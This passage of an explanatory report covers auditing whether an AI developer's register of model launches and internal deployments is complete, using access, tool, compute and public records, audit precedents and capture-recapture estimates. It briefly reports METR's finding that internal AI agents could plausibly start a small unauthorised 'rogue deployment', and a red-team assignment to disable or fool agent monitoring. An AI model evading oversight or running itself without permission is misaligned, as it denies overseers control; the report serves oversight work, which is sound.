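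An auditor can use the legal reports as leads, since any system they mention should also be on the list of internal deployments. But even a good risk report may omit some models. Delaney and colleagues advise companies that use several similar models internally to report on the riskiest one and explain why the argument extends to the others. This saves work for a regulator assessing the level of risk, but it leaves an auditor without the names of the other models. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted, but gave these questions lower priority than how companies use and monitor the models. The number and duration of deployments would be among the most useful figures for testing whether the list is complete.

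### METR's assessment of four companies

The closest thing so far to an outside inspection of internal use is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one release at a time, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment risk than the usual practice of examining a single model at its public release.

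Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential details could appear in the public report.

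METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down. A rogue deployment would be an extreme case of an event missing from the register. No employee would know about it, so the auditor could find it only through traces such as unexplained computing use.

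METR relied on the companies to identify their most capable models. The executive summary describes no search of a company's systems for a stronger model, though METR's own tests and the information on recent progress might have revealed that a company had named an implausibly weak one. METR also writes in the summary that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. Companies could also redact such information, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and some of its judgments.

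A company's answer could also go out of date during the assessment. Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic eight days after the assessment period began, so a list of Anthropic's strongest models that was accurate on February 20 might have been out of date by the end of the month. An auditor should therefore ask a company to list its internal models for the whole period rather than a single day.

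Even a fully verified answer would not have given METR a complete list of models, because METR wanted only the most capable ones, which set the upper limit on what an agent could do. A completeness test also has to find the weaker models. An auditor looking for unlisted deployments would need access to company records, and outsiders can get this kind of access. One METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, although the assignment was to look for ways to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents.

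### When internal use starts

Before searching the records, the auditor has to decide which date marks the start of internal use. The main candidates are the dates when anyone outside the training team first had access to the model, when it was first used for a privileged task, and when it was opened to the whole company.

Company-wide access is often the easiest date to find, because the company has to tell its staff. Developers can also schedule a review around it. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before making it widely available in-house. But a model may be opened to the whole company late or never. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, notes that some internal systems are open to everyone in a company and others only to select teams or executives. If only company-wide access counted,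 a team could use an unreviewed model for months as long as it did not share the model with the whole company.

The first privileged task is closer to the risk, since a model that edits training code can do more damage than one that answers questions about office policy. But somebody has to judge which tasks are privileged, and the first one may have left no record, because an engineer who asks a model for help with a training script may not think of that as a deployment.

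The best default start date for internal use is usually the day someone outside the training team first gets access. Permission systems record that date, and it normally comes before any wider use. The invented developer's auditor already uses it as the first-exposure date when assigning launches to a year. Access under the evaluation exemption does not count, for the reasons given above. If the training team uses the model for a privileged task before anyone else has access, internal use starts on the day of that task. Otherwise a team could have a model write its successor's code without the model ever counting as deployed.

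Suppose that in the invented developer's March case, two engineers outside the training team get access to the fine-tuned model on March 3 and connect it to the code-writing tool on March 10. The company never offers the model to the rest of its staff. Internal use starts on March 3, so a review completed on March 8 would be late, even though the model had not yet run any code. If internal use counted only once the whole company had access, the list would not include this deployment.

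For a system that changes every day, such as an internal assistant retrained each night on the latest company code, the review can cover the retraining process and set limits on the data, tools and users. Otherwise, a literal reading of the developer's rule would make every morning's version a launch event. With this approach, the start of the process is one launch event, and any change that goes beyond the limits is another. The auditor checks whether the engineers stayed within the limits.

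If the company suspends internal use of a model after a problem and later restores it, the auditor records both dates and compares the restored version with the last one that passed review. Restoring the same version with a new tool counts as a new launch event, but restoring it with tighter safeguards does not.

### Tracing access, tools and computing use

With the start date settled, the auditor looks for deployments in records that the review team does not control.

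The auditor first asks the staff who administer permissions for every access grant in the year that let somebody outside a training team query a model or load its weights. The request should include software accounts, because an internal program or another AI system can be a model's only user. These grants reveal lightly used models that would hardly show up in computing records, but not access by people who already had broad permissions, such as administrators who can open any snapshot without asking.

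Internal tools are the second source. The auditor lists the programs that call a model, such as coding assistants, code reviewers, graders and generators of training data, and reads the history of each program's settings. The settings usually specify which model answers the program's requests, so a change to them shows when staff began using a different model. The auditor would most easily find the March deployment this way, because the engineers had to enter the fine-tuned model's name in the code-writing tool's settings. The search will miss a model that someone runs from a private script.

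The auditor next checks computing use, because any model that answers requests uses chips. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of their internal inference, the computing used to run trained models, goes to internally deployed models. An auditor with access to the job records can look for inference that no listed model accounts for. Suppose that in March the invented developer spent 200,000 GPU-hours on internal inference, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The deployments on its register account for 180,000 and exempted evaluations for 14,000, which leaves 6,000 hours unexplained. The job records show which accounts used those hours and which weights they loaded. The method works best for heavy use, since a model that three people consult twice a day would use too little computing to notice.

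For each model use found, the auditor records the exact snapshot, the start and end dates, the users, the tools and permissions, and any safeguard that differs from the last reviewed version. The auditor then asks the responsible team whether it was a deployment, an exempted evaluation or part of a training run, and checks the answer against the permissions and job records. If something the team calls an evaluation ran every working day for four months and sent its output to the production code, it was probably a deployment. The auditor lists the deployments to compare with the register, and should finish the list before telling the review team what is on it, so that nobody can add the missing entries to the register in the meantime.

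## What checks of self-declared AI inventories have found

The auditor can use a list of deployments drawn from access, tool and computing records to look for events missing from the register. Knowing how many to expect would help, but there appears to be no published figure for an AI developer's launch register. The nearest evidence comes from federal agencies, banks, New York employers and a public leaderboard, where auditors or researchers have checked what organizations declared about their own systems.

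### Federal agencies

An executive order of December 2020 requires US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, except classified uses and research and development. For fiscal year 2022, 20 of 23 large civilian agencies reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, checked the 20 lists and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Five agencies gave complete information about every use they listed, and the other 15 lists had gaps or inaccuracies.

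GAO's staff compared each list with the official guidance, which specifies what an entry must contain and which uses to leave out. They also ran electronic tests for obvious errors and questioned officials. They found these faults:

| Fault | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Required details missing | 13 | 346 entries lacked the stage of development, for example |
| Stage of development not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 entries |
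| Research and development uses that did not belong on the list | 9 | 277 entries |
| Uses that the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 entries at the State Department |
| Duplicates | 4 | Eight entries had matching names and summaries, for example |

All these faults concern uses that the agencies had listed. The method GAO describes does not include searching contracts or computer systems for unlisted uses, so the figure of 15 out of 20 does not measure how many agencies left uses out. The five agencies whose lists had no such faults may also have omitted uses, as may the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration, which reported no AI uses.

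In an earlier review, published in 2021, GAO found that most of the federal law enforcement agencies whose employees used other organizations' facial recognition systems did not track which ones they used. GAO recommended that 13 agencies start doing so, and 10 had complied by November 2023. An AI developer's records could have similar gaps when a partner puts the developer's model into its own product, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in Bing.

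The agencies blamed the faults in their AI lists on staff errors and different readings of the instructions, among other things. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the permitted answers fit. The State Department listed research projects because it expected them to come into use later. Teams at an AI developer could easily disagree in the same way about when a model under evaluation belongs on the register.

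More than a fifth of the 1,241 entries were research uses that should not have been listed. Surplus entries in a launch register would make the deviation rate look lower than it is, so the auditor has to remove entries that don't belong as well as look for missing ones.

A self-declared inventory can grow and still be incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number of AI uses declared by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, but the totals don't show whether the agencies adopted more AI or declared more of what they already had. In New York City, a spokesperson said that the city's annual report in March 2026 documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Yet the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found in a follow-up to a 2023 audit that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City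 & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Growth in a developer's register would be equally weak evidence that the register is complete.

### Banks

Banks have kept lists of models for much longer than AI developers have. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. In 2005 the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, wrote that examiners typically review a bank's model inventory "for accuracy and completeness". But reports on individual banks are generally confidential, so outsiders learn little about how often examiners find a model missing.

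In 2011, the Federal Reserve issued guidance on how banks should manage their models. Its inspector general later examined two groups of models that the Federal Reserve's own staff use to decide which banks need closer supervision. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) concludes that the inventory covering these models fell short of the guidance for banks. Most of the models were also in use without the prescribed review and independent validation, partly because the reviewers had too few staff and a backlog of older models.

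The inspector general recommended that the Federal Reserve decide who maintains the inventory, how often they update it and what it must contain. The Federal Reserve agreed. The report's summary gives no count of models left off the inventory, so the case is better evidence of poor upkeep than of omissions. The committee that kept the inventory also reviewed the models. If an AI developer gave one group both jobs, an auditor could not treat the inventory as an independent record.

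US regulators have since replaced the guidance with a looser version. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on April 17, 2026, describes keeping comprehensive information on models "under development or in use" as common industry practice. The agencies say they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so an auditor cannot use it as a standard for listing language models.

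### Employers who decide whether a law applies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an annual independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audit reports and notices in the fall of 2023, as job seekers might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They checked 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Of these, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices, including 11 that had posted both.

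These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion. If two employers use the same software, the law may cover only one of them, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision. An employer without a posted report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be withholding the report. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law or is not subject to it. As a result, they could not count how many employers were required to comply.

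The researchers also had Consumer Reports write to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of 44 public audit reports. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from that count either, because the number of employers subject to the law is still unknown.

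Outsiders face the same difficulty when an AI developer publishes no system card for a model, as with GPT-4.1. An auditor inside the company can ask for the review or the written exemption, which the Cornell researchers had no power to do.

The published audits may also have been unusually favorable. They contained 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators start to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This doesn't prove that employers suppressed bad results, but it shows why an auditor cannot assume that launches missing from a register have the same deviation rate as the listed ones.

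The state comptroller's office then audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same documents and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has yet ruled on the 17, but the difference suggests that a more careful reviewer may find problems in a file that another reviewer accepted.

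The comparison does not measure how many employers the department had missed, because it left out any employer that had not published an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them by their published audits. Similarly, an auditor who reads every file on a launch register cannot tell from those files how many launches were never registered.

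Other parts of the comptroller's audit are relevant to completeness. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using such tools.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence if most complaints never reach the department. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, and it declined to set up a process for finding violations in other ways. A launch review that depends on teams to report their own launches has the same weakness, so reviewers cannot treat a month without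 reports as evidence that nobody launched anything.

### Unreleased models on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by having visitors enter a prompt and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. Its public ranking omits some of the models that answer visitors. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025, recording which models took part and what they answered about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. The researchers consider the main count very conservative because it leaves out the site's specialized leaderboards.

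The variants were missing from the ranking because the site's organizers let some companies test several versions at once and publish only the best score. The organizers had not announced this policy, and their official list of retired models was incomplete. It named 47 of the 243 public models, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that the organizers had almost stopped showing to visitors without notifying the providers, so the list omitted at least 158 of them.

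Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google, and they acknowledge starting the study after disappointing experiences with their own models on the site. The researchers may also have assigned some variants to the wrong company, because language models sometimes misstate who made them.

Of these checks, this one is the closest to a frontier developer's launches. It suggests that a company can let the public use dozens of unreleased versions around a single announced release. It does not show that Meta skipped any safety reviews, because Meta may have reviewed every variant internally or approved them as a group. At the invented developer, each variant with unreviewed weights would count as a launch event. The exemption for evaluations would not apply, since visitors to a public website are not named evaluators working in an isolated environment. The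 auditor can ask the developer which snapshots it sent to leaderboards and when, then compare the answer with the organizers' independent record of which ones they served.

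## Reconciling the register against independent records

Once the auditor has a list of launch events from records that the review team does not control, he or she can compare it with the developer's register, event by event. Accountants call such a comparison a reconciliation. For launches, it goes in this order:

1. Copy the register, so that entries added later stand out.
2. Choose the other records, and find out who edits each one and what causes a new entry in it.
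3. Obtain the data and check that the extract is complete.
4. Apply the agreed inclusion rule, which turns log rows into launch events, and set aside the changes with valid exemptions.
5. Match the events with the register entries.
6. Trace every event that appears on only one list, and keep the evidence for each explanation.
7. Add the missing events to the population before choosing which launches to test.

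### Two directions of test

The auditor can check whether the listed events happened by looking for each register entry in the other records. This might turn up a model that the company reviewed in June but never launched, and that entry has to come off the list. To find events missing from the register, the auditor starts from the other records and looks for each event in the register.

Passing the check in one direction is not evidence that the register would pass in the other. The auditor could trace all 40 of the invented developer's register entries to real launches and still not know about the March deployment. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, therefore treats occurrence (the recorded transactions took place) and completeness as separate claims.

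*Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, applies the same reasoning to tests of controls. To test a procedure for ensuring that a company bills every shipment, the auditor has to sample shipments, not bills. This is a closer precedent for launch reviews than the rules on account balances, because an audit of launch reviews also tests whether staff applied a procedure every time they should have.

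The guide also distinguishes the population from its "physical representation", the list or pile of documents from which the auditor picks. An auditor who wants to know about all of a year's payment vouchers but picks them from a filing cabinet can draw a conclusion only about the vouchers in the cabinet. Somebody may have removed a few or added some from another year. The guide therefore recommends a controlled source, such as a voucher register that the company has reconciled with the checks it issued.

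Some records allow tracing in only one direction. The AICPA's example is a filing system that leads from a voucher to the purchase order but not back. Similarly, a launch register may name the snapshot that each review covered, while the log of what the servers ran contains no review numbers. The auditor then has to match the two lists by other details.

### Why auditors of software changes look beyond tickets

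Auditors of ordinary software know the same problem. Many companies require an engineer to open a ticket before changing a live system. The ticket describes the change and collects the approvals. If the auditor takes the list of changes from the ticketing system, the list will omit any change made without a ticket, just as the register omits any launch made without a review.

In *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, Sathyanarayanan (2023), who manages audits at the accounting firm BDO, warns that relying solely on tickets "may not be sufficient". He advises auditors to find the best source for a complete and accurate list of the changes that reached production (the live system). He also points out that some tickets concern changes that never reached production, so a list of tickets can include extra changes as well as omit real ones.

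A request for such a list can be short. In *Population 4*, a help page from the compliance company Thoropass, Richards asks for the type and date of every production change in the period, excluding changes that stayed outside production. The company providing the list must also support it with screenshots, the query or source documents.

*IT Change Management*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, recommends comparing the number of changes made in production, which monitoring software can count, with the number that managers authorized. It recommends investigating any difference thoroughly, because a single unauthorized change can do severe damage. But comparing totals alone can miss gaps in the register. The invented developer's register has 40 events and the auditor's second list has 30, so the register looks complete by this measure, even though 6 of the 30 are missing from it.

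Inspectors regularly find auditors who have trusted a client's data too readily. *PCAOB staff offers observations, recommendations for auditors' evaluation of audit evidence* (Atwood, 2024) reports that, in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, 17 percent of PCAOB staff's comment forms involved auditors who had not done enough to test the accuracy and completeness of information from the company or of other data and reports. The figure is a share of comment forms, not of audits, and it covers every kind of data, so it doesn't show how often auditors accept a faulty list of software changes.

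### Ten candidate records

A launch could leave a trace in many of an AI developer's records. The table describes a typical arrangement, but companies differ, so the auditor has to confirm each point, especially how long the data are kept.

| Record | Who can edit it | What it misses | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving configuration history: which snapshot, prompt, filters and tools each service used, and when | Infrastructure engineers; some administrators can rewrite the history | Models run from private scripts; prompts or filters stored elsewhere | Often years, if the company keeps its settings under version control |
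| Log of access to stored weights | Storage administrators | Changes to prompts, filters and routing; use of copies made earlier | Often only weeks or months, because the log is large |
| Compute bookings | Infrastructure staff, and the teams that label their own jobs | Light use; changes that need no extra chips | Months for single jobs, longer for totals |
| Access grants | Administrators of permissions | Use by people who already had broad access | Past grants survive only if the company logs them |
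| Billing | Finance staff, and product staff who set up the billable names | Internal and free use; a change of snapshot behind an alias | Years, for accounting and tax reasons |
| Public list of models | Product or documentation staff | Internal deployments, private tests, silent updates | Until the next edit, though web archives may have older copies |
| Changelogs and retirement notices | Product or documentation staff | Everything the company did not announce | Usually years, but the company can change the text |
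| System cards | Often the safety staff who also run the review | Minor versions, and models that the company thinks need no card | Usually years |
| Cloud marketplaces, where other companies resell the models | The marketplace, using details from the developer | Models that the developer sells only directly; internal use | As long as the listing is up; the marketplace may keep a history |
| Regulatory filings | Legal staff, until they file | Events outside the law's definitions | Years at the agency, but often confidential |

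For launches to customers, the serving configuration history is usually the best place to start. Servers read these settings to answer requests, so a wrong entry tends to cause a failure that somebody notices, whereas a mistake in a changelog doesn't break anything. The history can also include changes to prompts, filters and routing, which the log of stored weights doesn't record.

Its weakness is that the engineers who launch models often maintain it. Sathyanarayanan describes how an engineer with permission to change a code repository's rules could set the required number of reviewers to zero and then approve their own change. He recommends reading the logs of these rule changes and of every user added or removed during the year. A list of users on a single date would not include someone who had access for one weekend. The IIA adds that auditors should check whether anyone can manipulate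 or destroy the company's audit trails.

The log of access to stored weights can reveal a model that never appears in the serving configuration, because even a private script has to load the weights from somewhere. The log is noisy because backups, evaluations and training jobs read the same files. It also doesn't record what happens to a copy after it leaves the company's storage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions custom weights that a developer transfers to a data center that a customer controls. The developer's log would show the copying but not what the customer did with the model afterwards, so each export of weights is worth asking about.

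The same paper warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve the most visible system and miss a riskier one among the checkpoints, customer versions and internal tools. The public records are the most likely to omit such a system because they describe what the company sells. Compute records can help reveal these omissions. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company that cannot fully account for its computing power may not understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

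Public records are still worth an hour or two of checking. A retirement notice proves that customers once had a model, and the company cannot easily retract it once they have read it. If no register from this year or an earlier one includes that model, the auditor has found a gap. The absence of a notice proves nothing. External drift monitoring can supply dates for unannounced changes.

Some of these records come from other organizations, which generally makes them stronger evidence. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. In a press release, the PCAOB (2024) classified a company's own invoices and shipping documents as company information, and bank records and customers' purchase orders as external. On that basis, the developer's bills to its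 customers are company information, but a cloud provider's bill for rented chips is external.

A marketplace's sales report is weaker evidence if the developer passes it on as a spreadsheet, because someone could have edited it. A new PCAOB (2025) rule covers this situation in financial audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor must find out where the company got the data and how it handled them, and must test either whether the company changed the data or whether its controls over handling them work. An auditor of launches can follow the same rule or ask the marketplace for the report directly.

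How long a developer keeps its logs can limit what the audit finds. If the developer deletes entries in its log of access to weights after 90 days and the auditor first asks for the log in January, everything before October is gone. Evidence of approval can also disappear, because engineers sometimes approve changes by chat and, according to Sathyanarayanan, some organizations delete chat messages after 60 to 90 days. An auditor appointed early in the year can ask the developer to save a copy of each log every month.

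### When several records share one source

Records can agree because somebody copied one from another. At many companies, a product manager fills in a launch form, and other staff use it to write the changelog, update the public list of models, submit the marketplace listing and set up a billable name. An auditor who finds the same launch in all four places has only one piece of evidence, the form. If the product manager opens the form only after the reviewers hear about the launch, a launch that skipped review may be missing from all four. The PCAOB's general principle is that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

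System cards and regulatory filings are often not independent of the register, because safety staff write the card from the results of the review and lawyers may well prepare the filings from the register. Either document can reveal that a carelessly kept register omits a launch the company has publicly described, but is unlikely to reveal a launch the reviewers never heard of.

To find out whether a record is independent, the auditor asks what causes a new entry and whether a launch could happen without causing one. A real emergency change is a good example to follow through the systems, because engineers fixing an outage at night are the people most likely to skip the usual forms.

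Some records depend on the register by design. For example, the software that puts models into service might not load a snapshot until the register contains an approved entry for it. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the serving configuration and the register will agree about every launch that goes through the software, so comparing them adds little. The auditor should test the safeguard itself by checking who can switch it off, how often anyone has overridden it, and whether staff can run a model without it.

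Even if two records are created separately, an administrator who can delete entries from both could hide an event from the reconciliation. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and expect the lower two to catch mistakes more readily than fraud. They consider the upper two, which address deliberate deception, not yet feasible. A reconciliation that finds no gaps is therefore stronger evidence against forgotten launches than against concealed ones.

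### Checking the extract

Auditors seldom work directly in the developer's systems. More often, an employee runs a query and sends them the results in a spreadsheet, and a small mistake in the query can accidentally omit events. The PCAOB requires auditors who use company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and to judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

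*Audit sampling* (2023), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, compares how seven large firms check reports extracted from a system. Some firms let their teams choose between testing the controls over the extraction and checking a sample from the report against the system. Others allow only the sample check. Inspectors saw the sample check most often, even at firms that permitted both.

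Tracing rows from the spreadsheet to the system shows that those rows are accurate. To check for missing rows, the auditor has to pick entries in the system and look for them in the spreadsheet. One of the FRC's examples works this way, by checking that suppliers' invoices appear in the report of what a company owes. The FRC also found that audit teams were often confused about the purpose of these tests. Some did not realize that they were checking whether a report was reliable, not whether the amounts in the accounts were right. Similarly, a perfect extract in a launch audit doesn't show whether the safety reviews were good.

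If possible, the auditor watches the employee run the query and keeps its exact text. Four things need checking:

- **Query.** It must read from every system that serves models, including older ones and those in other regions.
- **Filters.** A condition such as "status is active" removes every version that the company has since withdrawn.
- **Period.** The date field may record when somebody created a setting and not when it took effect, and a different time zone can move a launch on December 31 into the next year.
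- **Row count.** The number of rows should equal the system's own count for the same period. A round number such as 10,000 suggests that the export stopped at a limit.

At the invented developer, the first extract from the serving configuration history has 2,310 rows, but the system's own count for the year is 2,874. The auditor reads the query and finds a filter that keeps only active versions. Removing the filter brings back the missing 564 rows, which include the version that the developer tried on 1 percent of its traffic for a week in August.

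As a last check, the auditor looks for a few launches already known from the news or from customers. If one is missing, the query or the choice of record is wrong. The auditor should sort and label a copy of the export and leave the original untouched. According to PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), a converted document is only as reliable as the controls over its conversion.

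### Matching the two lists

The most exact way to match a model across records is by a hash of its weights, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If the reviewers recorded the hash of the snapshot they tested, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the file the servers loaded.

But the same weights will have different hashes if they are saved in another file format or split across more files, so a different hash is a reason to check what changed. And a matching hash doesn't prove that two records describe the same event, since opening a reviewed snapshot to a new kind of user is a second launch event with the same hash. Matching records therefore also requires comparing what changed and who the users were.

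Many registers contain no hashes, so the auditor has to rely on the snapshot's name and the date. Names are unreliable because a model may have an internal code name, a public name and an alias, and engineers sometimes reuse a name for a later version. A table of all the names for each snapshot saves a lot of time. The auditor can also question whether the logged model is the one on the server. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical model signatures, which would show whether the company deployed the same models that auditors tested.

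One event often produces several rows. A staged rollout from 1 percent of traffic to 10 percent and then to everyone leaves three entries in the configuration history, but it counts as a single launch, dated to the first stage. The register can also contain two entries for the same launch, for instance if one team reviewed its cybersecurity risks and another its biological risks.

A single register entry that seems to cover several launches is harder to reconcile. The IIA describes "blanket" changes, for which a company opens a master ticket every month or quarter and records a group of changes under it. This is reasonable for routine firewall updates, but in a launch register, an entry such as "customer variants, second quarter" could match almost anything. The auditor should accept it only for the variants that the review file names and the reviewers had in front of them. Any other variant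 counts as a launch event without an entry.

Dates rarely agree, even between correctly matched records. The register may give the day of approval, the configuration history the day of first exposure, and the changelog the day of the announcement. The auditor decides in advance how large a gap to accept, say 30 days, and examines any larger gap by hand. Even when the records match, first exposure before approval is a finding, because it means the review was late.

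### The 40, the 30 and the 24

The hypothetical developer's auditor compiles the second list from the corrected configuration history and from records of access, tools and computing use inside the company. Most rows are changes that the inclusion rule excludes or that have valid exemptions. After the auditor combines the rows that belong to the same launch, 30 launch events remain.

The register has 40 entries. Matching by hash and date links 17 of them to events on the second list, and matching by name and date links another 5. The auditor matches 2 more by hand after finding that engineers had used old code names, bringing the total to 24. The register has 16 events that the second list lacks, and the second list has 6 that the register lacks, so together they contain 24 + 16 + 6 = 46 distinct events.

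The 16 need attention even though they have review files, because the auditor doesn't yet know that they happened. The second list missed them for ordinary reasons. For example, one product team keeps its system prompts in its own repository, and some launches gave new kinds of customers access by contract, without any change to the servers. The auditor finds contracts, bills or repository entries that confirm all 16, but leaves them off the second list because this evidence turned up only through looking up events already on the register. Adding them would make the lists seem to agree more than they did, and would distort any estimate of the events that both lists missed.

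The auditor asks the responsible teams why the 6 events are missing from the register, then looks for documents that support their explanations. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence for a conclusion about a control, and it requires the auditor to resolve any conflict between sources.

One is the March deployment, which the team says was only an evaluation of the model. The auditor finds no written exemption for an evaluation and no review, so this is an unreviewed launch event.

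Another is the compressed version whose rollout began on December 29. The register lists it under the following year because the review team used the date of general release. The reviewers approved it on January 5, the day before that release but a week after the first users received its answers, so the review was late. The auditor moves the event to the earlier year and notes that the next audit should leave it out so that it isn't counted twice.

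In the third case, the review took place on time. On September 11, the developer's router began sending questions from a homework product for teenagers to a model that the reviewers had approved in May for business customers. The reviewers had examined this change and signed a report on September 4, a date the document system confirms, but a coordinator filed the report under the model's May entry instead of opening a new one. The change was therefore missing from the register, so it counts against completeness, but it is not a deviation.

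The other three still need tracing, but all 6 events go on the list whatever the explanations. The AICPA guide tells auditors who discover that a list has omitted items to select from a new one, so the auditor now chooses which launches to test from the combined list of 46 instead of the register's 40 entries. The new total is a minimum, because the list would miss any launch recorded in neither the register nor the auditor's sources.

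## Estimating how many events both lists missed

The auditor's combined list has 46 events, but some events may be on neither list. The auditor can't count those directly, but the overlap between the lists can help estimate their number. The register is probably missing few events overall if it contains nearly every event on the second list, and many if it contains only half of them.

Statisticians call this capture-recapture estimation because biologists use it to count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and counts the tags. If a tenth of the second batch carry tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

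### Uses outside biology

Laplace used a similar method in 1793 to estimate the population of France from birth registries, according to *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025). Epidemiologists now use it to check disease registers. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared routine telephone surveillance with hospital records in an Italian region and estimated that the telephone surveillance had picked up only about 14 percent of cases.

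National statisticians use the method on a far larger scale. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Post-Enumeration Surveys*, the bureau has checked each once-a-decade census since 1980 against an independent survey, matching people case by case to find those the census missed or counted in error.

Software engineers adopted the method in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between the faults they report gives an estimate of how many they all missed. The auditor's situation is similar, since the auditor also has to decide whether a search has gone far enough.

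No published work appears to use capture-recapture on AI releases. The closest example in AI is *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a related formula to estimate how many units an experiment on language models has not yet found.

### The estimate for 40, 30 and 24

The invented developer's events fall into four groups, and the auditor knows the size of three:

| | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
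|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not in the register | 6 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 30 | unknown | N |

Call the size of the register n1, the size of the second list n2, and the number of events on both m. The register contains 24 of the 30 events on the second list, or 80 percent. If it also contains 80 percent of all events, then

m / n2 = n1 / N, and so N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

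The two lists together have 46 events, so about 4 are missing from both.

This basic formula tends to give too high a figure when the lists share few events, and it breaks down completely if they share none, because m is then zero. Chapman published a correction in *Some properties of the hypergeometric distribution with applications to zoological sample censuses* (1951):

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 / 25 − 1 ≈ 49.8.

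Chapman's formula did better than the other two-sample methods in the simulations of *Assessment of bias and precision among simple closed population mark-recapture estimators*. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of case reporting in Belgium, used Chapman's formula because there were few cases, and the auditor has the same reason to use it. But the correction matters little here because 24 matches are plenty; Schwarz cites a recommendation to have more than 7.

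Chapman's estimate has a variance of

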